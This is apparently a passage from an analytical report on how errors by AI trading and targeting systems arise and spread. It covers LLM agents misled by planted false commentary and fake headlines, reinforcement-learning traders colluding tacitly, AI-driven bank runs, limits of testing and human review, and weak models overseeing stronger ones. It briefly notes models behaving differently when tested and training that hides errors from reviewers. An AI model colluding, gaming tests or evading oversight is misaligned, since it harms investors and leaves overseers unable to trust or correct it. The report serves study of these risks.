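Agents that agree with one another are useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues showed this in a simulated market for a single asset, where LLM agents traded alongside "noise traders" who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. The agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of this value. The larger the agents' share of the market, the closer the price stayed to the true value, and this held for every model the researchers used.

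Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, was the worst at correcting mispricing. In a market made up entirely of Sonnet agents, the price was off by an average of 2.1, compared with 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the least capable model. Sonnet placed smaller orders in response to the same mispricing, so it corrected the price more slowly. An investor may want a cautious trader, but a market full of cautious traders takes longer to react to news.

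In another version, every agent received eight pieces of false commentary each round, all claiming that the value estimate was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. Just after the true value jumped to 120, for instance, the commentary implied a value of about 92 to 96. The price was still near 100, so agents should have bought, but an agent that believed the commentary would sell.

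The agents often believed it. In markets made up only of LLM agents, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the error in a market of noise traders alone. Sonnet's orders pushed the price in the right direction only 42% of the time, worse than chance. With ordinary, mixed commentary, all three models' orders had done so 100% of the time.

This result is striking, but the comparison favors the noise traders because they can't read, so no false story could mislead them. Human traders can read, and they might have done just as badly after being told the same thing eight times a round. The agents also had no better-informed rivals, who in a real market would profit by buying what the agents were selling too cheaply. Ross and colleagues themselves stress that real markets have many linked assets and traders who adapt.

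The experiment also doesn't show that markets become more fragile as models improve. Each simulated market contained copies of only one model, so its agents would have behaved alike even if capable models in general don't. The researchers ran each setting of the false commentary only three times. The study provides some evidence that stronger models behave more alike, and good evidence that identical agents given the same false commentary can wreck a small market.

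### Following the crowd

Herding, where traders ignore what they know and copy everyone else, is a better-known way for them to make the same mistakes. LLMs seem to herd less than finance professionals. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment with LLMs in place of professionals. In the experiment, traders take turns to buy or sell an asset. Each can see what earlier traders did and has a private clue about the asset's value. The clue is usually right.

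The LLMs relied mainly on their own clues and made more rational decisions than the professionals had. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI advice could therefore lead to fewer price bubbles. But they also found that when the models were explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. A trading firm would naturally give a similar instruction.

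This result seems to conflict with that of Ross and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. In Hansen and Lee's experiment, each trader has its own clue, so traders who trust their clues bring new information to the market. The agents that read the false commentary made the same mistake because they had the same information, not because they copied one another, and even traders with no tendency to herd can make the same mistake for that reason. In practice, it matters how much of what AI agents read is private, because agents that use the same few news feeds have little private information to rely on.

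Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use a mathematical model to show that a shared AI model creates a risk that remains however many agents there are, like the floor in the formula above. They add that agents that defer to one another more under stress can start to move together even without shared news. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper describes how such a failure could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

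### One false headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena tested what happens when agents that overreact all trade the same share. They first gave three current LLMs a holding in one company and showed them a fake headline. All three sold everything. The models also sold everything when shown the hoax press release that cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in August 2000.

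The Emulex hoax fooled human traders too, which is why the price fell. But they read it at different times, and some doubted it or sold only part of their holdings. Wang and Saxena simulated a market with hundreds of agents that decide as the LLMs did. With 400 agents, a single fake headline caused a crash in every run because they all sold their entire holdings within one round of decisions.

A second test involved no false news. The simulated market first fell 9.2%, about as much as in the 2010 crash. Adding 400 agents based on a model that sells when prices drop increased the fall to 17.3%. In effect, these agents add another round of selling to the loop, though no lender forces them to sell. Automatic halts and loss limits outside the model removed both effects.

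The number 400 means little outside the simulation because it depends on how much each agent owns and how many others are willing to buy. Robinhood's customers have opened about 150,000 accounts for AI agents. These accounts are spread across thousands of investments, and most are presumably small compared with the funds that dominate trading in large companies. Shares in a small company with few regular buyers are more exposed, and Wang and Saxena identify them as the most likely targets.

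The designs that people copy do little to prevent this. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published schemes for LLM trading agents. None describes both checking the source of a news item and confirming it with a second source before trading on it. Seven had released their code, and four of these lacked a component described in their paper or documentation. In one case, the missing component was the risk-control agent. These are academic designs, and none of the released code could place a real order, so a bank's in-house system may well be better protected. But the most widely used design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and amateurs are likely to build on it.

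### Trading systems that learn to collude

Systems that act alike can also do damage slowly, without a crash. If several traders know something the rest of the market doesn't, competition normally makes them trade on it quickly, and the price soon reflects what they know. They would earn more as a group if each traded less, because the price would then reveal less of their information. When people agree to do this, they are colluding, which is usually illegal.

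In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several informed traders used simple reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error. The algorithms learned to collude by trading less aggressively, even though they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate. They made higher profits than they would have by competing.

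The algorithms learned to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. In markets with little random trading, an algorithm could infer from the price that a rival had traded too aggressively, and it responded by trading aggressively itself for a while. The threat of this response restrained all of them. In markets with a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for that to work, and the algorithms held back because of a mistake in learning. When aggressive trading lost money through bad luck, an algorithm sometimes stopped trying it and so never learned that the strategy was good on average. Since the algorithms all learned in the same way, they all developed the same bias against aggressive trading.

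The second route resembles the blind spots of Go programs that learn only by playing against themselves. Some collusion may therefore disappear if the algorithms become more capable, though more capable algorithms should also be better at the first route. The algorithms in the study were far simpler than LLMs and had a very large number of rounds to learn in. Real markets change faster and real firms use different systems, so tacit cooperation would be harder to sustain.

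Such collusion, like spoofing that nobody ordered, is an error if the firm would have forbidden it. It gives other investors worse prices and makes markets less informative. It may also make markets less liquid, which matters in a crisis.

Jakubowski (2026) reported on 12 November, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, that Hall had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity. In October 2025 Hall had told a committee of MPs that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. That statement doesn't conflict with his later warning about what AI could do, because it described what AI was doing at the time, and even then he named herding as a possible danger.

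### Faster runs on banks

Bank withdrawals, like trades, can be sensible individually but cause a crisis together. Banks lend out most of their deposits for years while promising customers their money at any time, which works only as long as most customers leave it there. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November that AI agents could change this. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his argument that agents might automatically move their customers' deposits when they notice a better interest rate elsewhere or signs of trouble at a bank.

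A bank with $10 billion in deposits and $1.5 billion in cash could lose $2 billion of those deposits within an hour if agents that react to the same signal controlled a fifth of them. The bank would have to raise the missing $500 million by borrowing or selling bonds, and a hurried sale could push down the bonds' price and weaken other banks that hold them. Each customer would have gained a little interest, and none of the agents would have made an error from its owner's point of view.

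Government deposit insurance partly protects against panic, because insured customers don't need to flee a failing bank, but it doesn't discourage an agent from moving deposits to get a better rate.

Customers can empty a bank quickly without AI. They withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Together that was about 85% of its deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review, which Barr led. Most of the money belonged to companies with far more in their accounts than deposit insurance covered, and many of these companies were in touch with one another. AI agents would make more difference at ordinary banks, whose customers have small balances and rarely bother to move them.

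The experts interviewed in October for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) doubted that agents would sweep people's deposits out of banks any time soon, citing technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Some banks have added to the hurdles by restricting outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Barr said that large banks had caught agents trying to act in retail accounts when nobody could verify that the customer had authorised them. Inertia seems the less dependable protection, since an agent's main attraction is that it does things its owner wouldn't get round to.

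On trading, Barr shared Breeden's worry about AI systems that react alike, and said that a flaw common to several of them could disrupt a whole market. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) adds that he was concerned about self-learning algorithms that manipulate markets. It also mentions a Federal Reserve survey in which 87% of respondents named AI as a notable risk to the financial system. That figure is weak evidence about trading errors, because the worries behind it include cyberattacks, the debts behind the AI boom and a fall in AI companies' profits.

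Few firms have yet given agents the freedom that these scenarios require. Barr said that autonomous trading with generative AI was not yet widespread. Business Quarter reports that in a survey published in October by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of the firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of these firms, had conditional autonomy at 22%, and had broad autonomy at only 2%. The Bank of England is now using simulated markets to study how AI agents behave as portfolio managers, as part of Logos, a project with the Bank for International Settlements.

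## Why testing and human review may miss an error

An army or a trading firm can look for a system's errors by testing it before use and by having people check its recommendations. Both methods work well against common errors but are less likely to catch rare ones, because a test may end before a rare error occurs, and a reviewer who almost never sees an error stops expecting one.

### What a clean test can show

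Suppose a targeting system makes a grave error in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent trials contain no such error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence that the rate is below *p* need enough trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which means

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials if none fail, or about 474,000 if one does. Drug regulators apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

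An error rate of one in 100,000 may be too high for a heavily used system. Showing that a system would make fewer than one grave error in 10 million decisions takes 30 million trials, more than even a war provides. If all 13,000 US strikes on Iran had hit proper targets, that would have shown only that the rate of wrong targets was below about one in 4,300.

Testers can easily ask a model a great many questions, but the rule of three applies only to independent trials. The 380,000 answers in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark came from only 151 scenarios, and a model that misunderstands a scenario will probably misunderstand most rewordings of it too. Similarly, testers may learn little more from 300,000 photographs of 300 naval bases than from one photograph of each base, which is enough to rule out an error rate of one in 100.

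Market crashes are even rarer. With so few cases the rule of three is inaccurate, but *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A trading system that made no mistakes in four historical crashes could still fail in as many as 53% of crashes. It may also have been trained on records of those four, which would make them a poor test.

Simulations can provide more test cases, but only of dangers their designers thought of. Testers also have to recognise failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If testers notice only half of a system's failures, they need twice as many trials to find the same number.

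A test without errors is little evidence of how a system will handle an opponent, because it only limits the average error rate on cases like those tested, and an opponent chooses different ones. The Go program KataGo could have played a huge number of ordinary games without revealing the blind spot that its attackers exploited. Testers can also search for weaknesses, and will find them faster than they would with random trials, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give them an error rate.

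Test results become less reliable each time the model is updated, because a new version, though usually better on average, may fail in cases that the old one handled correctly. The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models leaves little time to repeat the tests. Courtney (2026), in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, reports that the US armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorise software for their networks, and have no joint standard for the size of a test sample. Repeating 300,000 trials in 30 days means running 10,000 a day, which is feasible if a computer can mark the answers but not if officers have to. Researchers have also found that some models behave differently when they detect a test.

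### How people treat a machine's advice

Reviewers have to catch the errors that testing misses. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on how people handle AI advice in a military task. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

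In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey attributed the recommendation to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right also varied at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while a lot makes them more discerning. But these figures include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so the 16% could also mean that experienced people ignored good advice. Another result favours Horowitz and Kahn's explanation, because among people who had done badly during practice,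 those with the most AI background used the algorithm's advice correctly nearly 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for those with the least.

*What is Human in Judgment?* separates the two kinds of mistake. It compares 236 West Point cadets, who did the same task in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from the original survey. In the easier rounds where an AI contradicted their first answer, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the public had an estimated chance of about 18% of following it, and the cadets about 8%.

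Both groups were far more likely to make the opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice in about 45% of the rounds where the AI disagreed with them. That mistake can be just as deadly. According to the same paper, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

The participants had some reason to distrust the advice, which was wrong about as often as it was right. People trust a system much more when it is nearly always right. The paper cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

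Chatbots seem to get less scrutiny than the algorithm in the aircraft survey. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and let them consult a chatbot secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. The chatbot didn't cause all of these mistakes, because some people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. The chatbot also made people more confident in wrong answers, though people who enjoy hard thinking resisted its influence better, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw thinks people defer to AI because it is always available and its answers sound confident and rarely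 acknowledge that a subject is outside its area, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

People given AI advice also become less willing to admit ignorance. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" as an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them consult the AI less and overrule it more, but only partly undid the effect. An officer or trader has far more at stake than someone in an online experiment and may therefore be more careful, but also has less time and a superior waiting for an answer.

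### When most rejections are wrong

Even an attentive reviewer can seem obstructive, because most of their rejections may be mistaken. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The reviewer then makes 50 correct rejections and 495 mistaken ones, so only about 9% of the rejections are correct.

The reviewer cut the number of wrong recommendations that went through from 100 to 50, but a manager who goes through the 545 rejections will find that the machine was right in ten cases out of eleven. The bad rejections are easy to count because each one is a profitable trade that the firm missed or a launcher that escaped, while nobody can be sure what the good rejections prevented. The manager may well tell reviewers to overrule the machine less often, and reviewers who want a promotion will comply.

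If a needless delay costs $1,000 and a missed error costs $100,000, the good rejections save $5 million and the bad ones cost $495,000. Leaving aside the reviewer's pay, the review is worthwhile as long as a missed error costs more than 9.9 times as much as a needless delay. This threshold rises as the system improves, if the reviewer stays the same:

| Wrong recommendations per 10,000 | Good rejections | Bad rejections | Share of rejections that are correct | A missed error must cost at least |
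|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 53% | 0.9 delays |
| 100 | 50 | 495 | 9% | 9.9 delays |
| 10 | 5 | 500 | 1% | 100 delays |
| 1 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.1% | 1,000 delays |

For most trades, the last row would justify dropping the review, but the ratio can easily exceed 1,000 for a strike on a school or a nuclear alert. The calculation changes when delay is dangerous, as it is for a battery commander whose system has correctly identified an incoming missile.

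Real reviewers can do worse than the one in the example. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to check an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors planted in the assessments and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. At those rates, reviewers checking 10,000 cases with 100 errors would catch 44 of the errors and wrongly object to 990 correct cases. About a quarter of the experts' judgements were on planted errors, so they also had more reason to stay alert than someone who sees one error in a hundred.

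### Judging a system that knows more than its reviewer

As a system gets better, a reviewer's disagreement becomes weaker evidence that the system is wrong. Suppose a reviewer working alone answers two-choice questions correctly 80% of the time. If the system is also right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree. If the system is right 99% of the time, it is wrong in only about 4% of disagreements. A reviewer who overruled it every time would do great harm, usually replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Always deferring would be reasonable, but the reviewer would then never catch an error.

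Reviewers can avoid this problem if they know something the system doesn't. An officer who phones the port and learns that a furniture dealer has taken over the warehouse can catch an error without being better than the system at reading satellite images. The problem is worst when the reviewer and the system have the same information and the system reasons better about it, as it might when planning a campaign or pricing a complicated bond.

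Researchers have measured the problem mostly by having weaker AI models judge stronger ones, which is cheaper than using people. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges pass too many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, a fairly capable judge, spotted weak models' mistakes well but became too lenient as the models it judged grew stronger. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that a model was 15.5 percentage points less accurate as a judge on questions where it needed a user's help to improve a flawed answer.

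An AI's explanations of its answers don't necessarily help reviewers find errors. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the problems and its judge only 12.5%. When the stronger model argued for its own answer, judges became more inclined to agree with it whether or not it was right. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Engels and others, in which every method of oversight worked less well as the system under review grew stronger.

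Training may also make errors harder for human reviewers to notice, because developers train models partly on human approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that this training favours work that looks correct to people. It removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. The paper is about AI that does safety research, but the argument also applies to battle plans and risk reports.

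Checking an answer is still often easier than producing one. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used leading models from one half-year to judge those of the next. Comparing two answers side by side predicted the newer models' abilities better than scoring each answer separately, and the choice of judge among the three strongest older models made little difference. This is encouraging for choosing between systems, but a commander needs to know whether one particular recommendation is wrong, which is harder.

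### Pressure to drop the review

The amount of work to review can grow beyond what reviewers have time to check. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, multiplies the number of items by the time each one needs and compares the result with the hours available. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the day they fall behind by only 2.6 years. Cutting the time per item by 95% postpones it by 11.4 years. But reviewers also do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites a study of US patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid.

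Naito's argument is about patent offices and courts, where outsiders decide how many applications and cases to file. An army decides how many targets to consider, and a fund decides how many trades to make. Either could limit the number to what its reviewers can handle, but a rival might then overtake it.

Suppose review costs a trading firm $5 million a year in salaries and missed trades. Without it, the firm would have a 4% chance each year of an error that costs $200 million. Review therefore saves an average of $8 million a year and is worth keeping. A competitor that drops review has a 66% chance of avoiding such an error for ten years, and if it does, it will report $5 million more profit each year. Its managers will receive bonuses, and investors will ask the careful firm why it is slower. If the error would also cost other firms money, review is worth more to the market as a whole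 than to the firm that pays for it.

Careless firms can also lose out to competitors, and trading firms know that faulty software cost Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012, but such losses are rare and come late. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England already considers it unrealistic for humans to approve every action an AI agent takes.

The pressure on armies is more explicit. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate when they slow the use of new systems. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told an audience at SpaceX that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

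Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by how reliable the technology is. This is slightly unfair, because the strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact" and doesn't propose ending human approval of strikes. Hegseth may also be right that some of the old procedures only wasted time. But officers now have to justify delaying a system to test it, and they get credit in the next monthly report for fielding it quickly.

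### Ways to make review work better

Other AI systems could do some of the checking. If a human reviewer and an AI checker each catch half of all errors, 25 out of 100 errors will get past both, provided the two make independent mistakes. Buying the checker from a different company doesn't guarantee that independence.

Elasky and colleagues tested adding an independent critic, which told the judge whether it agreed with the stronger model's answer and why. In three of the five pairings, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding it made no difference. Judges in those two pairings also did less checking of their own once they had a critic. Where a critic helped, a single critique was nearly as good as a longer debate, so the method can require little extra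 work. The study covered only five pairings, and all the problems had answers that a computer could verify.

Critics may also be useful in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a model trained alongside a critic was less likely to learn to win a weaker judge's approval for bad answers. However, a similar study found that the problem got worse.

Naito objects that an AI checker needs checking itself. Human checkers do too, and a second imperfect check can still be worth having. Some checks also don't rely on a model's overall judgement. *FormalJudge* (2026) used an AI model only to extract simple facts from an agent's record, and a logic program to reason about them. Its accuracy stayed above 90% as agents became more capable, while the accuracy of ordinary AI judges fell. A logic program could apply a rule such as "no strike within 200 metres of a registered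 school", but it couldn't determine whether a rival is about to attack.

A second reply is to save slow procedures for the gravest decisions. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations could do irreparable harm, spending two hours on each takes 200 hours, instead of 20,000 for all of them. This works only if somebody can pick out the 100. At Minab the database listed the school as part of a naval base, so a procedure reserved for strikes near schools might never have started.

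The procedure could require reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's. People in the aircraft survey had to do this, and they followed wrong AI advice much less often than people who could go straight to Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Answering first is a plausible reason for the difference, but the tasks were too different to prove it. Forming an independent judgement takes almost as long as doing the work without AI, so this requirement suits only a small number of decisions.

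The cadets' results support a third reply, which is to train reviewers. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when an adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public made almost no distinction. This doesn't show that training was the cause, because the cadets were also better at identifying aircraft and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. They also rejected good advice at least as often as the public did. A policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on, so that they can recognise failures.

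Organisations can also plant known errors among the real recommendations, as *EduPanel* did and as airports do with images of fake weapons on X-ray screens. Reviewers then meet errors often enough to keep looking for them. The organisation learns what share of the planted errors reviewers catch, which it can't find out by counting how often they wrongly overruled the machine.

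## Why some errors cannot be undone

An error that gets past testing and review may do little harm if somebody can reverse it. A bank can refund a mistaken payment, and an air force can call its bombers home. But correcting the target database after the strike on the school in Minab can only help protect other schools, not undo the strike. Damage can also last because a rival has already hit back, a firm has gone bankrupt, or nobody remembers how to do the work without the machine.

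### How long it takes to stop

To stop an error, people have to notice it, decide what to do and then do it. Call the total time *T*. If the harm doubles every *d* minutes, then by the time they stop it, it has grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*)

When *T* is 30 minutes, harm that doubles every 10 minutes grows eightfold, and harm that doubles every 3 minutes grows 1,024-fold. The table compares the two doubling columns, which both start at $1 million of harm, with a loss that grows at a constant rate.

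| Time to stop | Doubles every 10 minutes | Doubles every 3 minutes | Steady $10 million a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $1.4m | $3.2m | $50m |
| 15 minutes | $2.8m | $32m | $150m |
| 30 minutes | $8m | $1,024m | $300m |

Harm keeps doubling only while each round of damage causes a bigger one. Forced sales by funds can have this effect in a thin market, but the doubling stops when the funds have no more shares to sell.

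Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute in 2012 (Popper 2012). The losses grew at a roughly steady rate, since no faulty order made the next one larger. When losses grow at a steady rate, stopping them in half the time halves the total.

Knight quickly noticed that something was wrong. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes senior staff watching a large position build up as the market opened. But their screen didn't show the account's limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so the router kept sending orders while technicians looked for the cause, although they could have stopped it first.

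AI can shorten both *T* and *d*. Suppose that noticing an error takes 10 minutes, deciding takes 15 and acting takes 5, so *T* is 30 minutes. Automatic alarms and an off switch might cut noticing and acting to almost nothing, leaving the 15 minutes people need to decide. But if faster trading has also cut the doubling time *d* from 10 minutes to 3, the harm grows 32-fold, compared with eightfold before either change. Letting a machine decide as well would save the remaining 15 minutes, but then nobody would check whether the alarm was false.

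### Missiles and retaliation

A mistaken ballistic missile launch cannot be corrected once the missile is in the air, however quickly someone notices the mistake. According to Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a new US president learns that a launch order can go out within minutes and that nobody can countermand it if the alarm turns out to be false. Russian missiles would take about 30 minutes to arrive. Confirming the attack and launching American missiles in time would use up most of that, leaving the president two or three minutes at best to weigh the options.

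The other side's response can make a smaller error impossible to undo. Suppose Southland's AI mistakes a Northland military exercise for an attack, and Southland sinks a Northland ship. An hour later, Southland discovers the mistake and blames the software. By then Northland may have fired back and killed Southland's sailors, and Southland's public will want revenge for them no matter how the fighting began.

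Northland also has little reason to believe the explanation, because a state that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. Southland could make its explanation more convincing by paying compensation, pulling its ships back or handing over the system's records. But the records would show Northland how Southland's system works, so Southland may prefer to keep them secret.

After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, it apologised, but the Chinese government rejected its explanation that the bombing was a mistake. The damage to relations was limited, though. The two countries were at peace and both wanted China to join the World Trade Organization, and by November they had agreed terms. During a military crisis between them, the same mistake would probably have been much harder to explain.

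### Which trades the exchanges cancel

Unlike armies, stock exchanges can reverse some mistakes. They cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, and both sides get back what they had. Exchanges judge these trades mainly by how far the price was from normal, not by whether the trader meant to make the trade.

After the crash of 6 May 2010, the exchanges cancelled trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40 (Schapiro (2010), *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). If a share's last price before 2:40 was $40, a sale at $16 was cancelled but a sale at $17 stood, and the seller lost $23 a share even if the price was back at $40 by 3:00. Many trades at badly depressed prices stood, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

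Cancelling a trade can also hurt people who made no mistake. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of those shares at $10 and sold them minutes later at $35, for a profit of $25,000. The exchange cancels the purchase but not the sale, so the trader owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at $40. The profit becomes a loss of $5,000. Some firms told the regulator that traders who fear this will hold back in a volatile market, just when buyers are scarce. These firms wanted exchanges to correct the price instead of cancelling the trade.

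The exchanges added to the confusion by choosing the 60% figure after the crash. In September 2010 the SEC (2010) approved fixed thresholds. Except in stocks where trading had automatically paused, exchanges would generally respond to an error affecting fewer than five stocks by cancelling trades at least 3%, 5% or 10% away from the reference price, depending on the stock's price. The threshold was 10% for errors affecting 5 to 19 stocks and 30% for those affecting 20 or more.

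Knight's error affected 154 stocks, so the 30% threshold applied. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of them, according to NPR. One was Wizzard Software. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market* that it had closed at $3.50 the day before and rose to $14.76. Most of Knight's trades were at much less extreme prices. Knight's loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in positions it had built up by mistake.

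Under these rules, trades in one $30 stock could have been cancelled if the price was off by 7%, but trades with the same error across 154 stocks had to stand. This is somewhat reasonable, because real news is more likely to be the cause when many stocks move together. But many stocks would also move together if many AI systems made the same mistake at once, and most of the resulting trades would stand.

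Knight asked the SEC for relief over the weekend and didn't get it, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). Its chief executive complained that "by any definition this was an error". The rules made some allowance for malfunctions, but only in an exchange's own systems. Schapiro later said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistake, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro: No "Concrete Plan" to Alter Erroneous Trade Rules*. That seems right, since a firm that could undo its worst trades would have less reason to prevent them.

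The loss also damaged Knight's reputation. Some partners stopped sending it orders, at least for a while. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported a further charge of $143 million for Knight's weaker brand and competitive position. Within a year Knight had merged with a rival.

### What instant settlement would change

Cancelling a US share trade is fairly simple on the day it happens, because cash and shares don't change hands until settlement on the next business day. Once settlement is final, undoing the trade means getting the cash or shares back from someone who may have spent or sold them, or gone bankrupt.

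Some digital ledgers can settle a trade the moment it happens, with cash and asset moving together. After an error, the two sides can still agree to reverse the trade with a new one, and a court can order a buyer to return the asset. Anton Deshchenko's view, quoted in e-Forex's *Bridging TradFi and Blockchain*, that errors on such ledgers leave "no recourse" therefore goes a little too far. Cabedo, Mancini-Griffoli and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Financial Market Infrastructures in a Tokenized Economy*, expect institutions to keep the power to intervene, because code can't use discretion in a crisis. But if AI agents have resold the asset five times in the minute since the error, any institution will struggle to reverse all the trades.

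Instant settlement would also prevent some errors from growing, because every buyer would need the full price in cash at the moment of the trade. Knight could hardly have paid for all the shares its router bought by mistake, so it would have run out of money long before 45 minutes had passed.

The same requirement would make a crash harder to survive. Firms now add up their purchases and sales and pay only the difference, a practice called netting. SIFMA's *The Future of Markets* (2026) cites an estimate that netting reduces the cash firms must pay by 98%, so $1 billion of trades might need only $20 million. Without netting, payments would be 50 times as large, though firms could use the same dollar several times a day. Firms short of cash in a falling market might have to sell assets to raise it, which would push prices down further. SIFMA represents securities firms that have done well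 under the present system, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

According to Ledger Insights' *IOSCO report on tokenization*, a review by the international body of securities regulators found that trading in assets on digital ledgers was growing but still small compared with ordinary markets. The review listed the finality of settlement among its main concerns.

### What remains after prices recover

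Markets correct most errors without anyone cancelling trades, because a share that is too cheap attracts buyers. In 2010 the Dow Jones index regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, and it closed higher than it had been at 2:42 pm, just before the steepest part of the fall. On the day of Knight's error, the Dow was up 0.25% at lunchtime. Knight had made a smaller error in October 2011, when a trading desk quoted prices based on leftover test data. It lost nearly $7.5 million, but neither Knight nor the market was in danger.

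A recovery in prices doesn't help someone who had to sell at the bottom. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares and owes $80 million, so its investors' stake is worth $20 million. The shares fall 15%, and the lender sells them all to get its money back. That leaves the investors with $5 million. If the price recovers the next morning, they have still lost three quarters of their money, and whoever bought the shares has made $15 million.

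Society as a whole may have lost very little in this case, since the money only changed owners. The lasting damage comes when a firm fails and others can't quickly take over what it did, such as lending to small businesses in its region. The claim that AI errors could do irreparable harm is therefore much easier to support for war than for trading. In finance, such harm would take something like a wave of bankruptcies, and neither the 2010 crash nor Knight's error came close to causing one.

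### Dependence on the system

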